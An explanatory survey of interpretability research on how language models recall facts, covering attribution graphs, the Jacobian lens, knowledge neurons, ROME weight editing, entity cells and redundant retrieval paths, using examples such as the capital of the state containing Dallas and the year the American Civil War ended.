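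A graph of this kind takes the attention patterns as given, so it doesn't explain why a head at the final position attends to "Dallas". The corrections appear as error nodes, which have no readable meaning. According to *what is the functional role of sae errors*, these nodes often carry a non-trivial share of the influence, especially on complex or rare prompts, which probably include many questions about obscure facts. The corrections also guarantee that the replacement model matches the original on the prompt, so the match isn't evidence that the features account for the answer.

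### The capital of the state containing Dallas

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used 30 million features to apply the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are successes.

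The Dallas graph uses hand-made groups of features with related meanings. The Dallas features activate a group for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate a group that makes the names of capitals in general more likely. Together, the two groups make "Austin" more likely. The groups are fairly loose. One Texas feature, for example, is active on text about Texas law and government, which has little to do with this question.

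Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed one group of features at a time in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the group for capitals, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the group for capitals, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. Some agreement between these tests and the graph was guaranteed, because their method forces the features before a chosen layer to change as the graph predicts. They consider the changes in the model's answer the most important evidence.

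In the most informative test, the researchers replaced the features for one state with those for another. They found a group of features for California by running the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. Training text is unlikely to give Sacramento as the capital of the state containing Dallas, so this is good evidence that the model can look up the capital of whatever state its features represent. The new features had to be activated more strongly when the new place was not a US state.

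The graph also contains a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that doesn't pass through Texas. The swap doesn't measure how much this path normally contributes, because a strong enough intervention on the state features could outweigh its effect.

The graph may also exaggerate the shortcut. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested the method on a toy model whose computation was known, and found that the transcoder could represent a multi-step computation as a sum of single steps. In the invented example above, the graph might show a direct effect of 0.5 from Dallas on "Austin" and none through Texas. The pressure to keep few features active can encourage this error. The error makes two steps look like one, so it would not explain why the Texas path appeared in the graph.

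The same kind of path appears in questions about places other than Dallas. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) used language models to label and group the features for 100 such questions, half with a US state as the unstated step and half with a country. The method found a group for the right state or country in 97 of them. Setting these groups to zero lowered the probability of the right capital, and doubling them raised it. The same was true for questions the model got wrong, so in some of those cases it may have identified the right state, but too weakly to give the right answer.

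### When the second step comes too late

A model can know two facts and still fail to combine them. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested whether models identify the unstated entity internally. Lindsey and colleagues note that earlier studies found genuine two-step recall in some cases but not all, and that this recall did not fully explain the models' behavior.

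*Hopping Too Late* (Biran et al., 2024) examines failures on two-step prompts. According to Cárdenas Piepereit's summary, the models identified the intermediate entity in early layers but took the second step in later ones. By then, the remaining layers may be unable to retrieve the second fact, even if earlier layers could have.

Biran and colleagues tested this by copying a vector from a later layer back into an earlier one and resuming the computation there. Suppose a model identifies Texas only in layer 20, but the layers that can supply a state's capital are around layer 15. Copying the vector from layer 20 into layer 10 sends it through those layers. Such patches corrected up to 66% of the previously wrong answers. The vector comes from the same prompt, so the patch adds no information that the model had not already computed. However, the additional processing could also help in other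 ways.

A model that can't complete "The war that began at Fort Sumter ended in the year" may still know that this was the American Civil War and that the war ended in 1865.

### Replacing the unstated step

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, looks for unstated steps without training a dictionary. It uses the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which works like the logit lens but first multiplies the intermediate vector by a matrix that estimates what the remaining layers would do to it:

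$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial x_{t'}^{\text{final}}}{\partial x_t^{\ell}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

The matrix describes how a small change to the vector at position *t* and layer ℓ affects the final vectors at that position and all later ones, averaged over 1,000 prompts. Because the matrix includes effects on later positions, the lens can pick up both the next word and words the model may use later. The lens also gives a direction for every token in the vocabulary, and researchers can use these directions to replace one word with another.

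In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers on the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts with an unstated step, such swaps produced the answer that fits the new step 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Swapping the direction for "spider" with another animal's took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answers directly, so the model seems to use the intermediate step before it has the answer. If the "spider" direction contained some of the answer "8", both swaps should have worked in the same layers.

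Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, tried the Dallas prompt on Gemma-3-4B, an open Google model with 34 layers. It gave the right capital for only 25 of 46 US cities and 30 of 51 cities elsewhere. Most of its errors stopped halfway, as when it answered "Florida" for Tampa. For the correct cases, they replaced the state or country with another one at a single token:

$$x' = x - (x \cdot d_{\text{old}})\,d_{\text{old}} + s\,|x \cdot d_{\text{old}}|\,d_{\text{new}}$$

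This edit removes the part of the vector that lies along the old word's direction and adds *s* times as much along the new word's direction, where *s* was 4.

| | US cities | Other cities |
|---|---|---|
| Layer from which the J-lens typically finds the state or country at the city's token | 7 | 15 |
| New capital after replacing the state or country at the city's token | 92% | 98% |
| New capital after replacing the city at the same token | 65% | 85% |
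| New capital after replacing the state or country at the final position | At most 8% | At most 22% |

From layer 23, the lens also shows "Texas" at the final position, but replacing it there makes the model answer "California" instead of "Sacramento". Zahedi and colleagues conclude that the model works out the capital from the state at the city's token and doesn't use the "Texas" that can be read at the final position. However, the failed swap rules out only this one direction. Copying the whole vector at the final position from the Oakland prompt did change the answer from layer 25 onwards.

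For cities outside the United States, the capital appeared at the final position no later than the country did in 77% of cases. This could mean that the model uses a memorised shortcut from the city to the capital. But replacing the country at the city's token changed the answer 98% of the time, which is hard to explain if the model skips the country. It may instead have completed both steps before the information reached the final position.

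### Features for known and unknown names

Some features seem to represent whether the model recognises a name. Lindsey and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Haiku with Michael Batkin, a name it doesn't know. It completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". When asked in the chat format what sport he plays, it apologised and said it could not find a record of him.

In the chat format, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default. When the model is asked which sport a familiar name such as Michael Jordan plays, known-entity features suppress this group, and the model answers "Basketball". When the researchers activated the known-entity features for Batkin, an unfamiliar name, the model named a seemingly random sport. Suppressing such features for Jordan sometimes made it express uncertainty. But activating the "unknown name" features did not make it refuse the question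 about Jordan, and the interventions had to be strong compared with the features' normal activity, so the researchers have probably found only part of the mechanism.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues had found similar features with sparse autoencoders in *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024). They asked for attributes of films, songs, basketball players and cities, including dates such as when a film came out. Pushing a chat model's activations towards "unknown" made it refuse questions about entities it knew, while pushing towards "known" made it invent answers about entities it didn't know.

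A model can recognise a name without knowing the requested fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous one that he did not write. Several known-entity features were weakly active, and suppressing them eventually led the model to decline to answer. Similarly, a model could recognise a famous war and make up the year it ended. An unfinished sentence makes this more likely than a question does, because it leaves little room to say that the answer is unknown.

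### Features for particular years

Govindan and colleagues looked for features that help models choose between facts from different years. They built attribution graphs for questions about sport, politics and culture from 2020 to 2024, mainly in Gemma 2 2B, and selected the features that were active on the words that give the year. Thirty-one features, concentrated in layers 4 to 7, appeared in every graph and had general labels, such as years that begin with "20". Other features appeared only for one year, and some of these had labels about events instead of numbers, including one in layer 7 labelled as responding to text about the coronavirus pandemic.

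To test the 31 shared features, the researchers compared the probability of the answer for the stated year with that of the answer the model would give if asked for the most recent case. For questions about 2020, the most-recent answer was 0.052 less probable than the stated-year answer before the intervention and 0.036 more probable after it. When the researchers applied the same intervention to 31 arbitrary features, the most-recent answer was still 0.050 less probable.

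The researchers call this an ablation, but it makes the features negative instead of just switching them off. The formula adds 1 to a feature's value and multiplies the result by −2, so 5 becomes −12. A ReLU feature is never negative in normal use. If many of the arbitrary features were inactive to begin with, the formula only moved them from 0 to −2, so part of the contrast between the two groups may come from the size of the change. Setting both groups to zero would show more clearly whether the model needs these features to use the year.

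### Changing one attribute and keeping the rest

A feature with a readable label may also affect answers it shouldn't. RAVEL, a benchmark by Huang and colleagues (2024), measures this for attributes of the same entity. Suppose a researcher intervenes on a model's activations so that it assigns one person another person's birth year. The model should then give the new year when asked when the person was born, but its answers about the person's birthplace and profession should stay the same. A useful score has to cover both requirements, because replacing the whole activation would meet only the first and doing nothing would meet only the second.

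In their tests on Llama-2-7B, Huang and colleagues got better results from directions trained to change one attribute and preserve others than from the features of a sparse autoencoder. The directions have an advantage because they are trained on examples of both kinds of attribute. An autoencoder learns only to reconstruct activations. This training doesn't require it to separate a birth year from a birthplace if the two often occur together, or to put everything about birth years into one feature. Sparse features are still useful when the researcher doesn't know in advance what to look for, because training a direction requires knowing which attribute it should change.

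### One France for several questions

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues wanted a single change that affects every attribute, the opposite of what RAVEL rewards. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 several unfinished sentences about France and replaced the J-lens direction for "France" with the one for "China" at every token, across a band of middle layers. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the study, lists the new answers as Beijing for the capital, Chinese for the language, Asia for the continent and yuan for the currency.

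The effect was less reliable in a larger test with 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and number words. The swap produced the intended answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Failures were most common where the lens had found little of the original word in the activations. For number words, the model may do the computation elsewhere, or it may represent small numbers in a way the lens doesn't capture. This makes the method less promising for dates. The basic lens also has directions only for single tokens, so a year that the tokenizer splits has none.

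The researchers compare the representations found by the J-lens to a "global workspace", an idea from neuroscience in which many brain processes share a small store of information. The result of the swap shows that different kinds of question rely on a common way of representing the country. Anthropic also argues that if the model kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, the swap would have changed at most one answer. But the swap covered every token and many layers, so it could have changed several copies at once if they all used the same direction.

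### Recall without the workspace

The researchers then removed most of this information. At each token in a band of layers, they set the ten most active J-lens directions to zero, except those for words the model was about to output. In Sonnet 4.5, the strongest version of this intervention lowered accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero, while scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general and academic knowledge, stayed at or near normal.

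Anthropic lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that don't involve the workspace. The evidence for this is mixed. MMLU includes the right answer among the options, so the model only has to pick it out. On TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer, performance fell well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5 with nothing removed from it. Some TriviaQA questions may describe their subject without naming it, which would require an intermediate step. The prompt "The American Civil War ended in the year" names its subject but offers no options, so neither test establishes whether the model could still complete it.

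The France experiment's apparent conflict with the claim may also come from a difference between the two interventions. Changing the workspace changed the answer to "The capital of France is", which is about as simple as recall gets. But that swap adds information about the wrong country, while the removal takes away one source of information about the right one. If the activations also identify France in some other form, the model can still answer "Paris" after the removal. Swapping the J-lens direction would then be enough to change the answer, even though the model doesn't need that direction to answer correctly.

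Another experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* shows that one piece of information can affect a model's output in more than one way. The researchers gave the model passages in Spanish, for example, and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the workspace. When asked to name the language, the model then said French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

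Simple recall prompts therefore test only a narrow part of how a model uses what it knows. They show whether it can produce a fact when the prompt names the subject and asks for the fact directly. A model can correctly name the capital of Texas and the state containing Dallas, and still fail to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. When a fact is only an intermediate step, the model may also use a different mechanism from the one researchers trace with simple prompts.

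To work out how old someone born in 1840 turned in the year the American Civil War ended, a model needs 1865 as an unstated intermediate step. Suppose a patch makes the model answer 1856 when a simple prompt asks for the year the war ended. If the same patch also changes the age from 25 to 16, the model probably uses the same stored date for both prompts.

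## Whether a fact sits in particular neurons, layers or weights

If a model uses the same stored date for several prompts, that date might sit in one identifiable place, such as a few neurons or the MLP of one layer. If so, disabling that place should remove the date and little else, and editing the date there should change it wherever the model uses it. Researchers have tested both predictions, mainly on facts such as capitals, occupations and birthplaces.

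### MLPs as key-value memories

The idea builds on the formula for an MLP. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, noted that it closely resembles the formula for looking something up in a memory:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

Here *x* is the MLP's input, and *k*<sub>i</sub> and *v*<sub>i</sub> are the input and output weights of neuron *i*. The function *f* sets negative values to zero. Geva and colleagues call *k*<sub>i</sub> a key, because it determines which inputs activate the neuron, and *v*<sub>i</sub> a value, because the neuron adds it to the residual stream when active. A neuron whose key matched "American Civil War" and whose value made "1865" a more likely output would store the date by itself.

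"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" examined what 160 random neurons respond to in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia. Graduate students read the 25 training passages that activated each neuron most and looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of them. They found at least one pattern for every neuron. In the lower layers, the passages often shared only their last word. In the upper layers, they more often shared a topic or meaning. For example, one neuron in layer 13 responded to text that broke off inside a time range, such as "between 3 pm and 7".

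The evidence that the values supply matching answers is weaker. Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens to each value and compared its top token with the word that followed the neuron's most activating passage. The two almost never matched in the first ten layers, and matched for at most about 3.5% of neurons in the upper layers. That is far above the 0.0004% expected by chance, but few neurons simply pair a pattern with its next word.

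A layer's output also usually combines many neurons. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 neurons, and in at least 68% of cases, the layer's top token differed from the top token of every neuron in it. An MLP can therefore work like a memory even if no single neuron holds a whole fact.

### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the few neurons that matter most for a particular fact. They used BERT-base, which has 36,864 MLP neurons, and 27,738 facts from ParaRel, with several rewordings of each. They measured each neuron at the blank, where BERT predicts the answer, with this score:

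$$\text{Attr}(w) = \bar{w} \int_{0}^{1} \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar{w})}{\partial w}\, d\alpha$$

*P* is the probability of the right answer, and *w̄* is the neuron's normal activity. As α goes from 0 to 1, the neuron's activity rises from zero to normal, and the integral adds up the resulting changes in probability. Because only one neuron changes in this definition, the score equals *P*(*w̄*) − *P*(0), the probability lost by switching that neuron off.

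For each wording, Dai and colleagues kept the neurons with scores above 20% of the highest. They kept only those shared by most wordings of the same fact, which should remove neurons that respond to grammar or particular words. They started with a cutoff of 70% of the wordings and adjusted it for each relation until its facts averaged two to five neurons. The average of 4.13 neurons per fact therefore reflects the range they chose and doesn't show how many neurons BERT needs.

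Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 29% of its original value, and doubling their activity raised it by 31%. For control neurons, chosen only for being highly active, suppression lowered the probability by 1.5% and doubling their activity lowered it by 1.3%.

The contrast shows that the selection found influential neurons. But it had picked neurons whose removal lowers the probability, so the drop was partly guaranteed. Removing these neurons also left more than two thirds of the original probability, so much of what BERT uses to produce the answer is outside them.

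"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" also tested whether facts could be changed by editing the output weights of the neurons it had linked to them. The edit subtracted the vector for the old answer from each neuron's output weights and added eight times the vector for the new one. BERT's answer changed in 48.5% of cases and became the intended one in 34.4%. The same edit to random neurons changed 4.7% of answers and never produced the intended one.

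#### Knowledge or a pattern of expression

*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) argues that such neurons capture patterns of expression, not knowledge. Some of Dai and colleagues' own results fit this view. Most of the neurons they found were in BERT's top layers, close to the output. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, while two with different relations shared 0.09, so some of the neurons seem to correspond to a relation rather than an individual fact.

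The neurons linked to the fact that Dublin is Ireland's capital were also much more active on a sentence calling Dublin "the capital and largest city of Ireland" than on one calling it an iconic destination in Ireland. Dai and colleagues take this as evidence that the neurons express the fact. However, a neuron that helps BERT write a city's name after the words "the capital of" would behave the same way, even if BERT had identified Dublin elsewhere.

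In a further experiment, the researchers set to zero the output weights of the 20 neurons that appeared most often among facts about birthplaces. They then measured BERT's perplexity, which is higher when a model gives the right answers less probability. It rose from 1,450 to 2,996 on birthplaces but by only 1.1% on other relations. This shows that the neurons matter for birthplaces in general, but not that they store where any particular person was born.

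Dates would allow a sharper test because different events can share a year. The American Civil War ended in 1865, and Abraham Lincoln died that year. A researcher could find neurons that help a model complete a prompt about the end of the war, then suppress them in that prompt and in one about Lincoln's death. If the probability of "1865" fell equally in both, the neurons would seem to promote that year as a word. If it fell only in the war prompt, they would be better candidates for storing the date the war ended.

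### Rewriting one association

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to develop their proposal that middle-layer MLPs recall facts at the last token of the subject. They tested this by changing the weights of one such MLP with ROME (Rank-One Model Editing).

In ROME, a key is the activity of all the neurons in the MLP, and a value is the MLP's whole output. The matrix *W*, which maps keys to values, stores the association between them. One fact can therefore involve every neuron in the layer, and an edit can change nearly every weight in the matrix, though the change has rank one, meaning that every row of it is a multiple of the same vector.

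Suppose a researcher wants GPT-2 XL to complete "The American Civil War ended in the year" with 1856 (assuming that it is one token). The researcher places the name after 50 short random texts and averages the neurons' activity at "War", which gives the key *k*<sub>∗</sub>. Next comes a search for an MLP output *v*<sub>∗</sub> that would make the model answer 1856. The search penalises outputs that change what the model predicts after "The American Civil War is a", so that the subject remains a war. The new matrix is then

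$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - W k_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

where *C* records how neurons tend to be active together in a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying the new matrix by *k*<sub>∗</sub> gives exactly *v*<sub>∗</sub>, because the denominator cancels. For any other key *k*, the output changes by

$$\hat{W}k - Wk = \frac{k_*^\top C^{-1} k}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}\,(v_* - W k_*)$$

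The fraction measures how similar *k* is to the edited key, giving less weight to patterns of activity that are common in ordinary text. If it were 0.05 for the Crimean War, the layer's output for that war would shift by 5% of the change made for the edited key. Of all the edits that give *v*<sub>∗</sub> for *k*<sub>∗</sub>, this one changes the layer's other associations least, measured by squared error on the sampled text.

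#### Success, paraphrase and specificity

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on false statements such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine". Success is the share of edits after which the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the true one. The paraphrase score applies the same criterion to reworded prompts. Specificity is the share of prompts about similar subjects with the same original answer, such as other physicists, for which the model still gives that answer a higher probability than the new one. The table gives results for 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL.

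| Method | Success | Paraphrase | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning one layer, with limited weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Fine-tuning either changed the answers for other subjects or produced edits that failed when the prompt was reworded, while ROME largely avoided both problems. Editing knowledge neurons hardly worked, although Dai and colleagues had developed that method for BERT, not GPT-2.

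The edits also generalised best where causal tracing had pointed. They worked best at the last subject token, and their paraphrase scores peaked at layer 18, close to where restoring MLP outputs had the largest effect (around layer 17). Meng and colleagues concluded that they understood where and how GPT stores factual associations.

The scores show that the new answer holds up under rewording, but not that the model has a consistent new belief. Teaching GPT-2 XL that the Space Needle is Seattle's iconic landmark doesn't make it name the Space Needle when asked for Seattle's iconic landmark, so changing the association in both directions takes two edits. An edit that changed the year OLMo2-1B gave as current hardly affected its choice of tense. Meng and colleagues did not investigate numerical knowledge, so their results may not apply to dates.

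An edit can also succeed without locating and removing the old answer. ROME computes an output for the edited layer that makes the model give the new answer, and a strong enough output could do so even if "1865" remained intact in other layers.

### Why locating a fact doesn't tell researchers where to edit it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared tracing and editing fact by fact, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 28 layers and 6 billion parameters, completed correctly. On average, causal tracing found the strongest effect around layer 6, which is where ROME edits GPT-J by default. But for many individual facts, the effect was strongest in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

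If an edit works best where the model stores the fact, ROME should do better at layer 6 on facts with a strong tracing effect there. It did slightly worse, with a correlation of −0.13. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. Hase and colleagues then tested how much of the variation in success they could predict:

| Information used to predict an edit's success | Share of variation explained |
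|---|---|
| The fact's tracing effect at the edited layer | 1.6% |
| Which layer the researchers edited | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

These figures are less striking than they look because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. That left little variation for tracing to explain, and most of the 94.7% probably reflects how much worse edits to the last layer scored.

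But the result doesn't depend only on ROME's near-perfect scores. Hase and colleagues also used fine-tuning and another editing method to replace, erase or strengthen facts. Across these experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. The result also held for paraphrase and specificity scores, for GPT-2 XL and for a second dataset.

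The link was clearest when the model was fine-tuned to give the right answer despite noise added to the subject's name, as in causal tracing. Even then, tracing explained only about 3% more of the variation.

#### Two different questions

Hase and colleagues argue that causal tracing shows where a model's activations carry information about a fact, while editing shows where a change to the weights can alter the answer. They don't conclude that causal tracing is wrong. Each layer adds to the vector at "War", so an edit in one layer may override what several others have added. Neither successful edits at layer 6 nor equally successful edits at other layers therefore show whether the model had stored 1865 at layer 6.

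This weakens the argument from ROME's success to localisation, but the average results still give it some support. Tracing highlighted MLPs at the last subject token, and ROME works better on average there than at other tokens. Hase and colleagues' result rules out the more specific claim that researchers can find the right layer to edit for a fact by tracing that fact.

Meng and colleagues suggested that any middle-layer MLP could store any fact equally well. Hase and colleagues similarly propose that many layers could store a fact and some happen to do so. On either view, edits should succeed in many layers, even if the model stored a particular fact in only a few of them during training.

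### Looking up an athlete's sport

Researchers may know roughly which layers retrieve a fact without being able to explain how those layers do it. In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to reverse-engineer how a model's early MLPs look up the sport an athlete plays, but they could not break the lookup into parts they could interpret.

One possible reason is that no rule links athletes' names to their sports. Nothing about the words "Michael" and "Jordan" implies basketball, and "Michael" is also the first name of the swimmer Michael Phelps, so the model has to memorise the combination. If the same neurons help to store thousands of such combinations, each neuron may contribute a little to recalling the sports of many unrelated athletes. These contributions can add up to the right sport even if none of them means much alone.

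GPT-2's comparison of years was easier to analyse because numbers have an order, and researchers could look for neurons or features that followed it. Recalling the year a war ended is more like recalling which sport an athlete plays, since no rule leads from the name "American Civil War" to 1865. The order of the years may help researchers decode the answer once the model has retrieved it, but it doesn't explain how the model gets from the name to the year.

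The failure is only weak evidence against localisation. A group of MLPs could store all these associations in a form that researchers can't read, as a compressed file can hold a text without containing recognisable words.

### Single neurons for whole entities

Dai and colleagues looked for neurons that stayed important across rewordings of one fact. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, instead kept the entity fixed and varied the attribute in the prompt, as in "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". They call a neuron that responds to one entity across such prompts an entity cell, after the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical brain cell that responds to one particular person.

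They recorded each neuron's activity at the last token of the name, and expressed it as *z*, the number of standard deviations above its average on 399 general prompts. They then ranked all the neurons in the model by

$$S = \frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z}$$

leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A neuron with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2 would score 18, while a stronger but less consistent neuron, with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 10, would score only 10.

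Yona and colleagues studied 200 popular people, places, films and other entities. For 99% of them, the top-ranked neuron in Qwen2.5-7B was in one of the first six layers. Dai and colleagues found their neurons mainly in BERT's top layers. The difference makes sense because Dai and colleagues measured activity at the blank, while Yona and colleagues measured it at the name.

#### Suppressing and injecting a cell

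The researchers tested whether a model depends on an entity cell by multiplying the cell's activity by a negative number. Multiplying the Obama cell's activity by −3 lowered recall about Barack Obama to 0.123, on a scale where 1 is normal recall and 0 corresponds to an unfamiliar name. Recall about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. For 131 of the 200 cells, the intervention substantially reduced recall about the cell's own entity without disrupting the model in general.

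Yona and colleagues describe this as evidence that the cells are necessary. But reversing a neuron's output does more than switch it off, as does Govindan and colleagues' intervention on year features. The reversed output could interfere with information about Obama from other neurons, even if the Obama cell isn't necessary.

They also tested whether activating one neuron is enough for the model to recall facts about an entity. They replaced the entity's name with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and set the vector at "X" to an average over many entities. They then set one neuron to a value based on its activity for the original entity. They counted this as a success if the first token of a correct answer was among the model's top five predictions.

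The model passed this test on 109 of 262 questions about the 131 entities when the name was present. On those 109, injecting the right cell succeeded 63.3% of the time. The average vector alone and a different entity's cell each succeeded 1.8% of the time. Adding more neurons helped with only one more entity.

The controls make it unlikely that an arbitrary strong disturbance would have had the same effect. However, Yona and colleagues tried nine injection strengths for each entity and reported the best, which they acknowledge may overstate the success rate. All the later layers also process the vector at "X", so a successful injection shows that the cell can provide them with the identity of the person in the question, not that it contains the name of Obama's spouse.

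#### Names and other models

The cells seem to respond to more than one form of a name. In Qwen2.5-7B, the top cell stayed the same across most misspellings of "Barack Obama", between "FBI" and its full form, and across several languages for "Paris". Yona and colleagues take this as evidence that the cells represent identity. But in their list, Madrid also shares a cell with the football club Atlético de Madrid, and Troy shares one with Helen of Troy. Some cells may therefore depend partly on the last word of a name.

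The results were much weaker in other model families. The table shows how many of the 200 cells passed the suppression test and for how many of those entities injection restored recall, using up to five neurons.

| Model | Passed the suppression test | Injection also succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

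In OLMo-7B, suppressing the Obama cell also affected recall about Trump. Qwen2.5-7B kept the same top cell for 190 of the 200 entities after instruction tuning, but the newer Qwen3-8B gave weaker results. Entity cells may therefore be common in one version of Qwen without being a general feature of language models. The study covered only popular entities, and obscure ones may not have such a cell.

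### More than one path to the same fact

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, asked which layers have to process a name before a model can answer. For each of two models, they used 2,000 CounterFact prompts that the model completed correctly, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is".

They first looked for the earliest layer after which the name needs no further processing. To test a layer, they copied its output at the name into all the later layers and checked whether the answer stayed the same.

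They then searched for a smaller set of layers that would be enough. For the Civil War prompt, this would mean sending the vectors for "American Civil War" through only a few chosen layers. In all the skipped layers, activations from a prompt about the Crimean War would replace those at the name's position. If the model still answered 1865, it didn't need the skipped layers to process the right name. The search starts at the input and skips as many layers as possible at each step.

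To find another path, Hochman and colleagues repeated the search but allowed the path to end in any layer.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
| Layer after which the name needs no more processing, on average | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Steps in the main path, on average | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| Main paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Prompts with a different second path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
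| Layer where the second path ends, on average | 13.9 | 18.1 |
| Steps in the second path, on average | 9.5 | 10.5 |

The step count includes the input vector. In about a third of the prompts, the researchers could also make another working path by joining the start of the main path to the end of the second.

The last vector on a path was usually necessary but often not sufficient. Replacing it and everything after it at the name with activations for another entity made both models lose the right answer in more than 99% of main paths. When the later layers received that vector but all earlier layers received activations for another entity, Llama failed in 44.5% of cases and Qwen3 in 56.1%, apparently because later tokens also read information from the name in earlier layers.

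Hochman and colleagues conclude that it is simplistic and misleading to say facts are stored in specific MLP layers, and that models store each fact across several layers. Their results show that several layers take part in recall, but some may only prepare the name for a lookup or change the form of the answer. Even in a path with six steps, a single layer could connect the American Civil War with 1865.

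The second paths are harder to interpret. They sometimes send a vector straight into a layer that would normally receive it only after much more processing, and the researchers say they don't know whether a model uses these paths when nobody intervenes. A second path can also share layers with the main one, since the two only have to differ. But the search tried only a small fraction of the possible combinations, so it could have missed other paths.

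As a check, they repeated the search, giving the skipped layers an earlier vector for the right name instead of activations from another entity. The paths found this way had almost the same number of steps on average but ended about three to four layers later, so their depth depends partly on the method.

Redundant paths could help explain why tracing and editing disagree. Hochman and colleagues suggest that an edit succeeds if it changes any step the computation needs, even if the model stores the fact elsewhere. They ran no edits to test this.

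### Recognising an entity and retrieving its attributes

The two 2026 studies seem to contradict each other because they tested different parts of the process. One finds that a single neuron can restore recall, and the other finds that recall takes several layers. An entity cell could help the model recognise the American Civil War, after which several layers retrieve the year it ended. In that case, injecting the cell would restore the answer because those layers still run normally.

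Redundancy is harder to reconcile with the suppression results, because losing one neuron should not matter much if a model has several ways to retrieve a fact. However, all the paths begin with the same name, and reversing a neuron's sign adds a misleading vector that can affect every later layer. This could block several paths at once.

Hochman and colleagues also tested whether the vectors on each path contained enough information to reproduce the entity's full name in another prompt. This worked for only 12.9% of main paths in Llama and 9.1% in Qwen3. The result suggests that a model doesn't have to recognise an entity explicitly before retrieving a fact about it, though a vector could identify an entity well enough for recall without enabling the model to write out the full name.

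Differences between models may explain part of the apparent conflict. The evidence for entity cells is strongest in Qwen2.5-7B, which Hochman and colleagues did not test. It was weak in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, which both studies tested. Qwen2.5 may rely on single neurons more than the other two do.

Setting an entity cell to zero in Qwen2.5-7B and repeating the path search would directly test what the cell does. If the model could still reach the year the war ended by another path, the cell would be one of several ways to identify the war. If every path failed, and the model also could no longer give the year the war began or the names of its generals, the cell would be necessary for recognising the war. If the model lost only the year the war ended, the cell would be much closer to storing a single fact.

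## Facts planted in training data and followed through training

When a pretrained model completes "The American Civil War ended in the year" with 1865, nobody knows which sentences it learned the date from. It may have learned the year from accounts of the war, or memorised the answer to nearly the same question on a quiz page. Filtering out such questions and retraining would not settle this, because a version in French or in broken English could still be in the data. Some researchers therefore train models on facts about invented people. They control every sentence that states these facts, so they know what a model could have learned and from where.

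### A hundred thousand invented people

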